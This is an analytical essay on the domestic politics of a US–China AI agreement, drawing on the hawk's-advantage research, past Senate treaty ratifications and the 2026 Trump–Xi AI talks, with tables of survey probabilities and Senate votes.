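Leaders see intelligence reports that voters don't, so voters have to judge an agreement partly by who supports it. Suppose a voter thinks an agreement is as likely to be good as bad, and believes that a hawkish leader would back 80 of every 100 good agreements and 10 of every 100 bad ones. If he backs this one, the chance that it is good is 80 in 90, or about 89 percent. Support from a dovish leader who would back 95 of every 100 good agreements and 70 of every 100 bad ones raises the chance only to 95 in 165, or about 58 percent.

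The table adds a more suspicious voter, who initially sees only a 20 percent chance that the agreement is good. Many Republicans might start out equally suspicious of an AI agreement, because few of them trust Beijing to comply.

| Leader's position | Chance it is good, for a voter who started at 50% | For a voter who started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk supports it | 89% | 67% |
| Dove supports it | 58% | 25% |
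| Hawk opposes it | 18% | 5% |
| Dove opposes it | 14% | 4% |

With these invented numbers, only a hawk could persuade the suspicious voter that the agreement is probably good. Opposition from either a hawk or a dove would be very damaging.

The hawk's advantage depends on the voter believing that he would reject a bad agreement. If she thought he would sign half of all bad agreements to claim a victory, his support would raise her estimate of the chance that an agreement is good from 50 percent to only 62 percent.

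This reasoning differs from following a party leader out of loyalty, as some of Barber and Pope's respondents may have done, because a hawk's support for an agreement should reassure people who dislike him as well as his own followers.

### Testing the hawk's advantage

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used a series of survey experiments to test whether voters treat hawks and doves differently. The main experiment, which Mattes and Weeks (2018) summarized for general readers, took place in April and May 2017. In it, 1,200 American adults read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 during a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. The researchers described Richards at random as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Democrat or a Republican. Half of the respondents read that he withdrew troops and canceled military exercises, and the other half read that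 he left policy unchanged.

Withdrawing the troops raised disapproval of President Richards by 35 percentage points if he was a dove and by 12 if he was a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, they punished both kinds of president, but the dove more. If China responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk but still punished the dove.

Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the difference. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they considered a hawk who made peace to be moderate. Richards's party can't explain the difference, because the researchers assigned it independently of whether he was a hawk or a dove.

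For most of the experiment, the hawk's advantage was only that he lost less support than the dove. Even the hawk would have been more popular if he had done nothing, unless China responded well. But Richards got nothing from China in return for his gesture, and no inspectors checked what China did next. Any president would probably lose less support over an agreement that bound both countries, and the gap between hawks and doves might shrink too.

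Hawks may also fail to use their advantage. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* (2018) that a leader tough enough to reassure voters may be unwilling to make the concessions a deal requires. Nixon was moderate enough to accept Beijing's position that Taiwan and the mainland were one China. They doubted that Trump, who was about to meet North Korea's leader, would go as far. They also thought Democratic voters might reject a deal simply because it was his, which would weaken the effect on the people a hawk is supposed to reassure.

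Elections can make hawks hold out even longer. In a mathematical model from *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), hawks can renegotiate more effectively after an election because they can credibly threaten to walk away. If voters choose candidates based on what they expect them to do after the election, this advantage can lead a hawk to reject a deal that would benefit both countries or, in extreme cases, to accept a worse deal than a dove would.

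### Whose endorsement counts

Support from experts, as well as from presidents, might persuade voters. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, studied when experts can change opinions on foreign policy and when only experts from the respondent's own party can. They put nine experiments into a 2012 national survey, eight of them with about 2,000 people each. The questions included whether to ratify the treaty on the International Criminal Court, how to respond to China's management of its currency, and whether to bomb Iran's nuclear program.

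For each question, a comparison group read only background. The other three groups also read an expert opinion, which was the same for all three, but the researchers attributed it to experts in general, to Democrats or to Republicans.

On issues where many people disagreed with the experts or had no opinion, and the parties were not far apart, every version persuaded people, even when the experts came from the opposing party. On issues that already divided the parties, neutral experts did not persuade people. People followed experts from their own party, which pushed Democrats and Republicans further apart.

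An AI agreement with China is probably one of the less partisan issues for now, because the parties are close on most AI safeguards and many people have not thought about a treaty at all. If so, scientists and retired officers could still persuade voters in both parties, but they would lose much of that influence if an agreement became a partisan issue. This is a reason to find Republican supporters early, before a Democratic president or candidate becomes the best-known advocate.

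The survey predates Trump's presidency, and his voters may respond differently. Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues* describes experiments in which Trump voters cared much less than others about what party leaders in Washington thought. When respondents in general read that other people in the survey wanted the United States to comply with an international center that settles investment disputes, their own support for complying rose significantly. Hearing that most Republicans favor talks with China might therefore persuade a Trump voter more than a Republican senator's endorsement would.

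However, Alley (2023) found that cues from party leaders could change the views of most types of partisan in their own party on military alliances, though some individuals held rigid views. He divided each party's supporters by how isolationist they were and how ready to use force, then ran two conjoint experiments. Leaders may therefore be able to persuade some isolationists. But both studies are about long-standing institutions, and nobody has published a similar test on an AI treaty.

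### The votes a treaty needs

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. With 55 or 56 Democrats in the new Senate, an AI treaty would need 11 or 12 Republicans even if every Democrat voted for it, compared with four or five for most bills. Because many Republican senators mainly fear losing a primary, the hawkish and nationalist voters who turn out in primaries have a strong influence over treaties.

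A president can avoid needing a two-thirds vote in the Senate by making an executive agreement. Some of these go to both chambers for approval by simple majority, as part of Nixon's first arms deal with Moscow did in 1972, and others need no vote. Barack Obama made his 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a ratification vote, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Kreps and colleagues argue that skipping the Senate left the deal without support from both parties and made its survival depend on who was president.

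Ratification doesn't make an agreement permanent. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2, and in 2019 Trump withdrew from a treaty on medium-range missiles after accusing Russia of violating it. Each treaty had lasted about three decades, while the United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three years. Senate approval may have helped the treaties last, because a president who wins over the other party leaves fewer people eager to undo the agreement. But American politics was less divided for most of those years than it is now.

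### The extra price a dove pays

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) gives the most detailed account of how presidents win these votes. It argues that dovish presidents can get arms treaties ratified but have to offer more in return than hawkish ones. It supports this with a mathematical model and two pairs of historical cases.

In the model, a politician cares about resources left for use at home and about the country's share of some international prize, such as influence. If the country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *r*, the politician's satisfaction is:

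(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

The first part is what remains for use at home. The second is the country's share of the prize, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the politician values it. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

Suppose both countries spend 20 percent and a treaty would cut both to 10 percent. The table uses a *g* of 0.8 for a hawk and 0.45 for a dove, values chosen only for illustration.

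| What happens | Hawk's satisfaction | Dove's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Both countries cut | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| The rival cheats and keeps spending 20% | 1.17 | 1.05 |

The hawk and the dove both like a treaty that the rival obeys. If the rival cheats, the hawk is worse off than with no treaty, but the dove is still slightly better off, because the savings at home matter more to her than the lost influence. So she would sign even if she expected the rival to cheat. Senators who know this can't infer from her signature that the treaty is safe, so they look for reassurance elsewhere.

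The endorsement can come from a hawkish senator who specializes in defense and sees the same intelligence as the president. The president can win it by offering a side payment, usually more military spending in areas outside the treaty. Other senators can still learn from the endorsement when they know about the side payment, because a hawkish expert would demand more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one. Kreps and colleagues call the extra concessions a dovish president has to make the "ratification premium".

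The table shows Republican support for some major treaties with Moscow and for the 1996 nuclear test ban, which many other countries also signed.

| Treaty and year signed | President who signed | Senate vote | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile, 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 98% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (D) | No vote | – |
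| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), 1987 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | G. W. Bush (R) | None against | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 32% |

### Nixon, Carter and the arms limitation talks

Nixon needed the support of the military chiefs for the SALT I agreements, which limited missile defenses and new long-range missiles. He offered them money for a new submarine and bomber, but he wanted those weapons anyway. He also told an aide, Alexander Haig, to persuade influential people on the right that the president was "not being taken in". Haig expected trouble from conservative Republicans but wrote that "they have nowhere else to go". No prominent politician to Nixon's right could offer them a tougher policy.

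Jimmy Carter did not have a reputation as a hawk when he signed SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, in June 1979. He had spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating all nuclear weapons, canceled the B-1 bomber, and agreed to return the Panama Canal to Panama. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat who had accepted SALT I, compared the new treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, who had presidential ambitions, also opposed it.

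The White House then turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military matters. Nunn said he would support the treaty in return for a larger defense budget. He and two colleagues asked for real increases of at least 4 to 5 percent, while Carter had requested 3 percent. Carter resisted for months, partly because liberal senators had warned him against expanding weapons that the treaty didn't cover. On December 12, he announced an increase of about 4 percent.

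By then, senators had grown more suspicious of Moscow. In late summer they had argued over a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and at the end of December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Carter gave up on ratification. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgment that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August. Nobody can test that claim, but a Senate committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 in November, after the argument about Cuba. The delay probably mattered as much as Carter's reputation, because no side payment could make up for the effect of the invasion on the treaty's chances.

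### Bush, Obama and the price of New START

The treaties in the second pair are more alike in content. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed nuclear warheads and relied on inspections from an earlier treaty. John Kerry called it the flimsiest treaty the Senate had ever considered, but no senator voted against it. Obama's New START set a limit of 1,550 and introduced new inspections, but it passed only after months of argument.

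Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have said "trust us", but legislators did not trust Obama to have made the best deal. Obama promised $80 billion to modernize nuclear weapons, then raised the figure to $85 billion. Most of this was meant to win over Jon Kyl, the Republican whom colleagues treated as their negotiator. Administration officials had at least 30 exchanges with Kyl, but he still withdrew his support. Obama kept his funding promise and won over another conservative, Bob Corker of Tennessee. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents also endorsed the treaty.

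The comparison is imperfect because relations with Russia had worsened since its 2008 invasion of Georgia, and some Republicans simply wanted to deny a Democratic president a success. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that partisanship and hawkishness have the same effect in their model, so votes can't be used to tell them apart. Democratic presidents may therefore face the ratification premium partly because of their party. A Republican president would avoid it in either case, because Republican senators are inclined to support him and Democrats usually favour arms control.

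Ordinary voters played little part in the ratification of New START. In a December 2010 Pew survey, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Obama could win ratification without persuading the Republican base as a whole, as long as enough Republican senators thought their voters would forgive or not notice a vote for the treaty.

### The nuclear freeze and Reagan's treaty

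Voters were much more active in the early 1980s, when a mass movement called on the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched to Central Park in New York. That November, voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following year.

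Ronald Reagan opposed a nuclear freeze, arguing that it would preserve a Soviet lead. The Senate rejected the freeze, and in 1984 Reagan carried 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The freeze movement showed that a proposal can win referendums in conservative and liberal states without changing how people vote for president. Supporters of AI limits, who have similar majorities in polls, could easily face the same problem.

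In 1981, Reagan offered not to deploy new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Moscow refused, and he began deploying the missiles in 1983 despite large protests. In 1987, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

Many conservative activists were furious about the treaty. They expected the Soviet Union to cheat and feared that Europe would be exposed to its larger armies. Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", and newspaper advertisements compared him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who had appeased Hitler. Several of the Republicans competing to succeed Reagan also opposed the treaty.

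Reagan told conservative critics of the 1987 INF Treaty that his military buildup had made Moscow accept an offer it had once rejected. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country could send inspectors to the other's bases and keep some permanently outside a missile factory, and Reagan often repeated the Russian proverb "trust, but verify". He also said that some of his critics had accepted deep down that war was inevitable. Only four Republican senators voted against the treaty, and George H. W. Bush, who supported it, won the party's presidential nomination.

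Reagan's hawkish reputation therefore didn't prevent a revolt among activists, but it seems to have stopped it from spreading to senators. A Democrat who signed the same text would have faced the same accusations without Reagan's record to refute them. The freeze movement's contribution is less clear. It may have pushed Reagan to take negotiations more seriously, though his supporters credit the missiles that the protesters tried to stop.

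### The leader on the other side

The usual account of why hawks have an advantage in making peace does not explain Gorbachev, who was a dove. Goldfien argues that doves are more willing to compromise but less credible to voters. Where leaders face elections, credibility at home matters more, so hawks are better placed to make peace. In autocracies, doves are better placed because a leader can act on a preference for peace without having to persuade voters. The best pairing would then be a hawk from a democracy and a dove from an autocracy, such as Reagan and Gorbachev, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the late 1970s.

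Both cases ended in agreement, so they can't show how often such pairs fail. But Mattes and Weeks found support for part of the argument in a November 2019 follow-up experiment with 1,455 people in the United States. Respondents disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they did not expect his country to keep its promises (Good Authority, *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban*, 2020).

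Voters judging an AI agreement with China will therefore consider Xi Jinping's reputation as well as that of a hawkish American leader. If they see Xi as a hawk, they will probably want more proof of compliance than Reagan needed to offer once Gorbachev had started to change Soviet policy.

### The disabilities treaty of 2012

Treaties can fail in the Senate even when they don't involve a rival country. In December 2012 the Senate voted on the United Nations convention on the rights of people with disabilities. George W. Bush's administration had negotiated the convention, which was modeled largely on an American law that a Republican president had signed in 1990. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader whose right arm had been disabled in the Second World War, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to show his support. The convention got 61 votes to 38, five short of the two thirds needed.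 Eight Republicans voted for it, and all the votes against came from Republicans.

Home-schooling parents led much of the opposition. Michael Farris, the founder of their main legal organization, warned that a clause about the best interests of the child would let officials inspired by the UN overrule parents on how to educate disabled children. Supporters replied that the UN committee could only make recommendations, and the Senate's resolution declared that existing American law already met the treaty's requirements. These assurances did not persuade enough Republicans, and many of them had also signed a letter opposing a vote on any treaty before the new Congress met.

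Dole's failure is consistent with the hawk's advantage. He had campaigned for disabled people for decades, so skeptical parents could learn little from his support about the risk to their rights. They would have learned far more from an endorsement by Farris. To reassure nationalists about an AI treaty, advocates would similarly need support from people known for defending American sovereignty, and a retired general known for favoring arms control might be the wrong choice.

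The case also shows the power of a small group that cares intensely. The people who would have gained from the treaty were mostly abroad, while the parents believed their own children were at risk. An AI treaty could produce the same imbalance if opponents persuaded people that foreign inspectors would read their chatbot conversations.

### Arguments that reassured skeptics

**Verification** is the most familiar argument for arms agreements, but senators seem to demand more of it when they distrust the president who negotiated the agreement. The Moscow Treaty passed easily with weak inspections, while New START had stronger ones and was much harder to pass. Both parties strongly distrust China, so even a hawkish president would probably need inspections to win support for an agreement with it.

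**Strength first** means building weapons, or promising to, so that an agreement doesn't look like weakness. Reagan did this before he negotiated, while Carter and Obama did it afterwards to win votes. A president who does it early can present the agreement as the reward for toughness, but doing it late makes him look as if he is trading weapons for support, as Carter's advisers feared. In both cases the treaty limits less than its main figure suggests, because some of the military effort moves elsewhere.

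Sceptics also want **reciprocity**. After SALT I left the Soviet Union with more missiles, Jackson won an amendment demanding equal numbers in the next agreement. Reagan could say that the Soviet Union was giving up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Equal limits on AI would be harder to justify to voters who believe the United States is ahead.

Concerns about sovereignty are the hardest to settle with legal text, as supporters of the disabilities treaty discovered. Even New START, an agreement with a single country, raised fears of hidden restrictions, and Obama had to write to senators that it would not limit American missile defense. Advocates of an AI treaty might do better to name what it would not restrict, such as which models Americans may use at home, than to make a general promise to protect sovereignty.

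### Where AI differs from missiles

"Trust, but verify" will reassure voters less about an AI agreement if the president can't explain what inspectors would verify. INF inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. Governments could count advanced chips too, and large data centers are hard to hide. But inspectors outside a building can't tell whether its chips are training a dangerous new model or serving customers. A finished model is a file that someone can copy quickly. Developers also learn to get the same performance from fewer chips, so a limit on computing that works now may be too loose in a few years.

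Side payments create another difficulty. Carter could offer more conventional forces without adding to the missiles SALT II limited. A president who sought hawks' votes for an AI treaty by funding more military computing would be buying the kind of chips the treaty was meant to control. China would have good reason to object, whereas Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the spending Carter and Obama promised.

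The biggest political difference between missiles and AI is private ownership. Governments owned the missiles, so a president could order their destruction, but the most advanced American models belong to companies with investors, customers and super PACs. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to bind those companies, whatever form the international agreement took. Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups take part in arms control debates. On trade, more groups demand something in return, and they inform Congress themselves, so the president has less of an information advantage. An AI treaty would resemble a trade agreement in this respect.

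That would also weaken the hawk's advantage, which depends on leaders knowing more than voters and most legislators. A president has better intelligence than anyone else on whether China is cheating, but AI companies often know more than the government about what their systems can do. If a hawkish president said a limit was safe and the head of a leading company said it would cripple American research, voters would have no obvious reason to believe the president.

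It is also less clear who counts as a hawk. Steve Bannon is hostile to both Beijing and the AI companies. His support for a treaty could reassure voters who fear being cheated by China, but it would do little to reassure those worried about overregulation, because he wants to restrict the companies anyway. An endorsement from David Sacks would reassure them much more.

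## How Trump's supporters reacted to AI talks with China in 2026

Trump's populist supporters did not visibly revolt over his AI talks with China in 2026, but he had given them little reason to, because he had not offered China any limit on what American companies could build. He met Xi Jinping three times that year, and by late November the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. American officials said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

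### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May. Their officials then planned the first AI talks between the two countries since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline, Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent hoped the two countries would reach a common view of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control. But he blamed OpenAI's managers for the attack on Hugging Face and said the AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

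Xi visited the White House four days later. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same position. But Xi used the visit to urge safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On September 25 the White House announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

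On November 16 the Commerce Department then restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Bessent had pushed for such action for months and got it hours before he left for Asia with Trump, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and Trump announced "joint guardrails". He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

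The dialogue itself moved more slowly. Bessent had said in early November that it would cover AI testing methods and a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of November 17, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). They later set the next round for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

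### Where the American and Chinese accounts differ

The two governments' September announcements were almost identical, as the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The table lists the main differences between the American and Chinese accounts of both summits.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
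| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Trump's term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| What the leaders discussed in Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Preventing security risks and keeping AI "under human control" |

The new name gave Trump something to show his followers. He posted that Xi "seemed to like" it, and the White House said the leaders had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's description.

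Neither government put the military understanding into a written statement after the Shenzhen talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi called in general terms for keeping AI under human control.

Bessent also described the understanding in two ways during the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target mid-battle would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Meanwhile, on September 30 Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

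The understanding goes further in one respect than the 2024 pledge by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But without a written text, either side can later deny what it agreed to.

### What Trump told his supporters

Trump presented the guardrails as compatible with the United States keeping its lead. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on the day he announced them. He also promised to keep pushing for data centers, told communities to make the companies pay, and said he would not let American companies build them abroad.

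Trump committed to some kind of regulation, which he had resisted in September. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are compatible if "globalist" means rules made by many countries or by an international body. He described the guardrails as an arrangement between "the two of us", and nationalists who resent the United Nations may find a bargain between two powerful leaders easier to accept.

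Bessent argued more carefully that the AI race and the risk of autonomous warfare were "two very different" matters. He thought the United States had to stay ahead in the race, partly because its AI companies offered the best defense against attacks using Chinese models. But he said that keeping a human in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

A voter who accepts this distinction can support the military pledge without worrying that America is giving up its lead. But the distinction works only for commitments that don't slow development. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit how powerful a model anyone could train, Bessent could not say the limit had nothing to do with competition.

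Trump did not promise his supporters an American law to put the guardrails into effect. He also did not offer Beijing inspections or a pause, and officials said export controls were not up for negotiation.

### Bannon's plan to shut China out

Bannon wants limits on American AI companies and also fears China, but he would cut China off from American technology rather than make a deal that restrains both. "I want to shut it down," he said of Chinese AI in an interview reported in WYSO's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). He would also expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies.

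Bannon claims that China's AI industry depends on the United States. In October 2025, the network that carries his show summarized his view as a warning that "Wall Street corporatists and Silicon Valley elites" were arming the Chinese Communist Party with chips, money and AI (RealAmericasVoice (2025), in *BANNON*). On this view, Washington can stop Chinese AI by ending the supply. It could then "take our time", as he put it, and set up a regulator, perhaps modeled on the Atomic Energy Commission.

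This answers the usual objection that American rules would let China win, and it doesn't require Beijing's agreement. If he is right about China's dependence, the United States has no reason to bargain. Someone can therefore fully agree with him about the dangers of AI and still see a treaty as a needless concession.

This argument may overstate how heavily China depends on American technology. Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building its own, although he thought its chip industry was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, a complete cutoff would slow Chinese developers, but they could still catch up if the United States took too long over its regulations.

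Expelling researchers could even help China. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions years later, according to a Carnegie Endowment study cited in NPR's report on the interview. If such researchers were forced to leave, many would probably take their skills to Chinese laboratories. The Daily Signal reported that Bannon has also called for sending hundreds of thousands of Chinese students home because he thinks the Communist Party needs technical expertise. But that need is at least as good a reason to keep people with such expertise in America as to send them back.

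Advocates of an agreement might do best to focus on the uncertainty in Bannon's plan. They could ask his listeners what Washington should do if the cutoff only partly works, and present a verified limit as the fallback. Strict export controls would still be useful in that case, because they would give China more reason to negotiate.

### How pro-Trump media covered the summits

Bannon seems to have said nothing publicly about the November understanding. He criticized the administration that month over chips. The celebrity news site RadarOnline reported that he accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department of ignoring Treasury warnings about chip sales (*MAGA Firebrand Steve Bannon Turns Up Heat on Trump Administration*, 2026). On December 2 he called chips "the central issue of our national security" and compared them to nuclear weapons, while complaining that Trump was giving reporters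 a museum tour (RadarOnline, *Steve Bannon Brands Washington a 'Dumpster Fire'*, 2026).

Jack Posobiec, a pro-Trump broadcaster who traveled to Shenzhen with the White House press corps, made the same comparison for the opposite purpose. In Human Events' *POSOBIEC* he called AI and semiconductors "the new nuclear weapons of the information age" and said it was "all on the table". He described the trip as historic and likened the meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin to the Yalta conference of 1945, an odd choice for praise because American conservatives have long condemned Yalta as a sellout to Stalin. Posobiec was enthusiastic before anyone had announced terms, which suggests he was responding to Trump's role in the meeting rather than to any agreement on AI.

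In September the same outlet had reported Xi's appeal for cooperation under a neutral headline, *Xi tells Trump US, China should 'strengthen cooperation' on AI*. A Democratic president who hosted Xi and heard the same appeal might have drawn more criticism.

These examples come from broadcasters and editors, whose audiences may think differently. Pollsters do not appear to have published any survey of Trump's voters about the dialogue, the incident channel or the guardrails.

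### Dealmakers, hawks and the tech right

Some conservatives favor a broad bargain with Beijing, mostly for economic reasons. Before Xi's visit, the *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Deep state bureaucrats are sabotaging Trump’s last chance for a China megadeal* (2026) argued that Trump should build a lasting economic relationship that would improve the lives of average Americans. It presented bureaucrats as the obstacle and Trump as the one who could overcome them. An advocate could make the same populist case for an AI agreement by arguing that only Trump could get it past the officials and companies that benefit from rivalry.

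A bigger package might also let Trump offer his voters a visible benefit. In Shenzhen he said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", and the consultant George Chen told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that a farm deal could help Trump after Republican losses in agricultural states. Combining farm sales with AI measures could make an agreement politically riskier for Republicans to oppose, though the sales themselves wouldn't make anyone safer from AI.

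The Heritage Foundation, by contrast, warned against such bargains. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) argued that Trump should keep American leverage over Taiwan, technology and Iran, and that observers should judge the September summit by whether both sides carried out their commitments. This position does not rule out an AI agreement, but a pledge without a text or a timetable would not yet count as an achievement by that standard.

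More distrustful hawks point to China's record. In late 2025, TheBlaze's column *Buckle up* accused Beijing of trying to dominate AI by "cheating the global system". It cited criminal charges against two Americans and two Chinese nationals over a plan to illegally export about 400 advanced chips. Someone persuaded by this would probably want inspectors before accepting any limit, and might doubt that even inspectors could catch everything.

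Trump's cabinet was divided too. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wanted stricter chip controls than Lutnick did. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although Lutnick's department issued it. Lutnick and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had favored selling American chips to China. Trump said he wanted to sell only "older chips", but warned that if America didn't sell them, the Chinese would "make them themselves".

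The tech right has little reason to oppose the current talks, which put no limits on companies. Better relations with Beijing could also help companies that want to sell in China. Trump's condition that rules must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" protects these companies' interests too. The tech right would probably resist binding limits on AI development, whether Congress or a treaty imposed them.

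No large group on the right clearly favors mutual limits on AI, because the populists who most want to restrain AI companies don't want to bargain with Beijing. The business figures most willing to trade with Beijing oppose restraints. Bessent comes closest to combining the two concerns. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said Bessent was signaling that reducing AI risks with China was a priority but would not come at the expense of measures such as limiting chip exports.

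That position may reassure hawks, but it leaves out the concession China probably wants most, which is looser export controls. Remler called the controls "the key obstacle to China's AI progress" and expected Chinese officials to raise them in any negotiation. Republican voters may be more flexible than the hawks, since most told the Reagan Institute they would support easing some technology restrictions in exchange for minerals and farm purchases.

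### Whether support from the left helps

Many on the left want much more than the guardrails. Bernie Sanders wants Trump and Xi to agree to a treaty pausing advanced AI. After the Shenzhen summit, Representative Yassamin Ansari again called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, and wrote that it "can't wait until 2027". She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of the technology.

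Demands like these could help Trump by making guardrails look moderate. Ronald Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze and later signed a treaty with Moscow that was clearly different from the freeze movement's proposal. Trump could likewise reject Ansari's ban and present a narrower agreement as the sensible alternative.

If Sanders and Ansari became the best-known supporters of an agreement with China, Republicans might dismiss it as a Democratic cause. Support from the left is therefore probably easiest to use after Trump or another Republican has proposed the agreement. Advocates still can't exclude the left, because a treaty would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

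China claims that it wants specialized AI for industry and isn't pursuing an all-powerful superintelligence. If that is true, Beijing would give up little under a mutual ban on superintelligence, and a hawk could call the ban one-sided. If the claim is false, the hawk has another reason to distrust Beijing. Sanders would have to address both objections in his treaty, and a promise from Xi would not be enough to resolve either one.

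Human control of weapons is an easier place to start. In June, Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in the military's use of AI. Congress has passed neither. If Republicans voted to write the Shenzhen understanding into law, the United States would at least have its own written version, and Trump's association with it would make the vote politically safer for them.

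### What the talks show about the hawk's advantage

If Trump counts as a hawk, he should lose little support by conciliating China. So far he has faced no obvious revolt from his supporters over the AI talks, which is consistent with that prediction.

Other explanations fit just as well. Loyal supporters may approve of whatever Trump does with Xi. Many may not have noticed the AI talks, since the Nvidia scandal and a series of technology outages in the United States dominated the news around the Shenzhen summit. Polls that included Trump's critics could help distinguish loyalty from the hawk's advantage, because only the hawk's advantage predicts that his support for an agreement would reassure those critics.

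Trump is also no longer clearly a hawk on China. He imposed tariffs and insists that America must win the AI race, but he calls Xi "my friend" and has repeatedly avoided confronting him over AI. Asked about the dispute over chips, he said neither view was wrong, describing one as not wanting to "insult China" and the other as going "down and dirty". Voters who remember the tariffs may trust him to refuse a bad deal, but those who follow Bannon's complaints about chip sales may already suspect that he would accept one. Bessent's endorsement might persuade these skeptics more than Trump's would.

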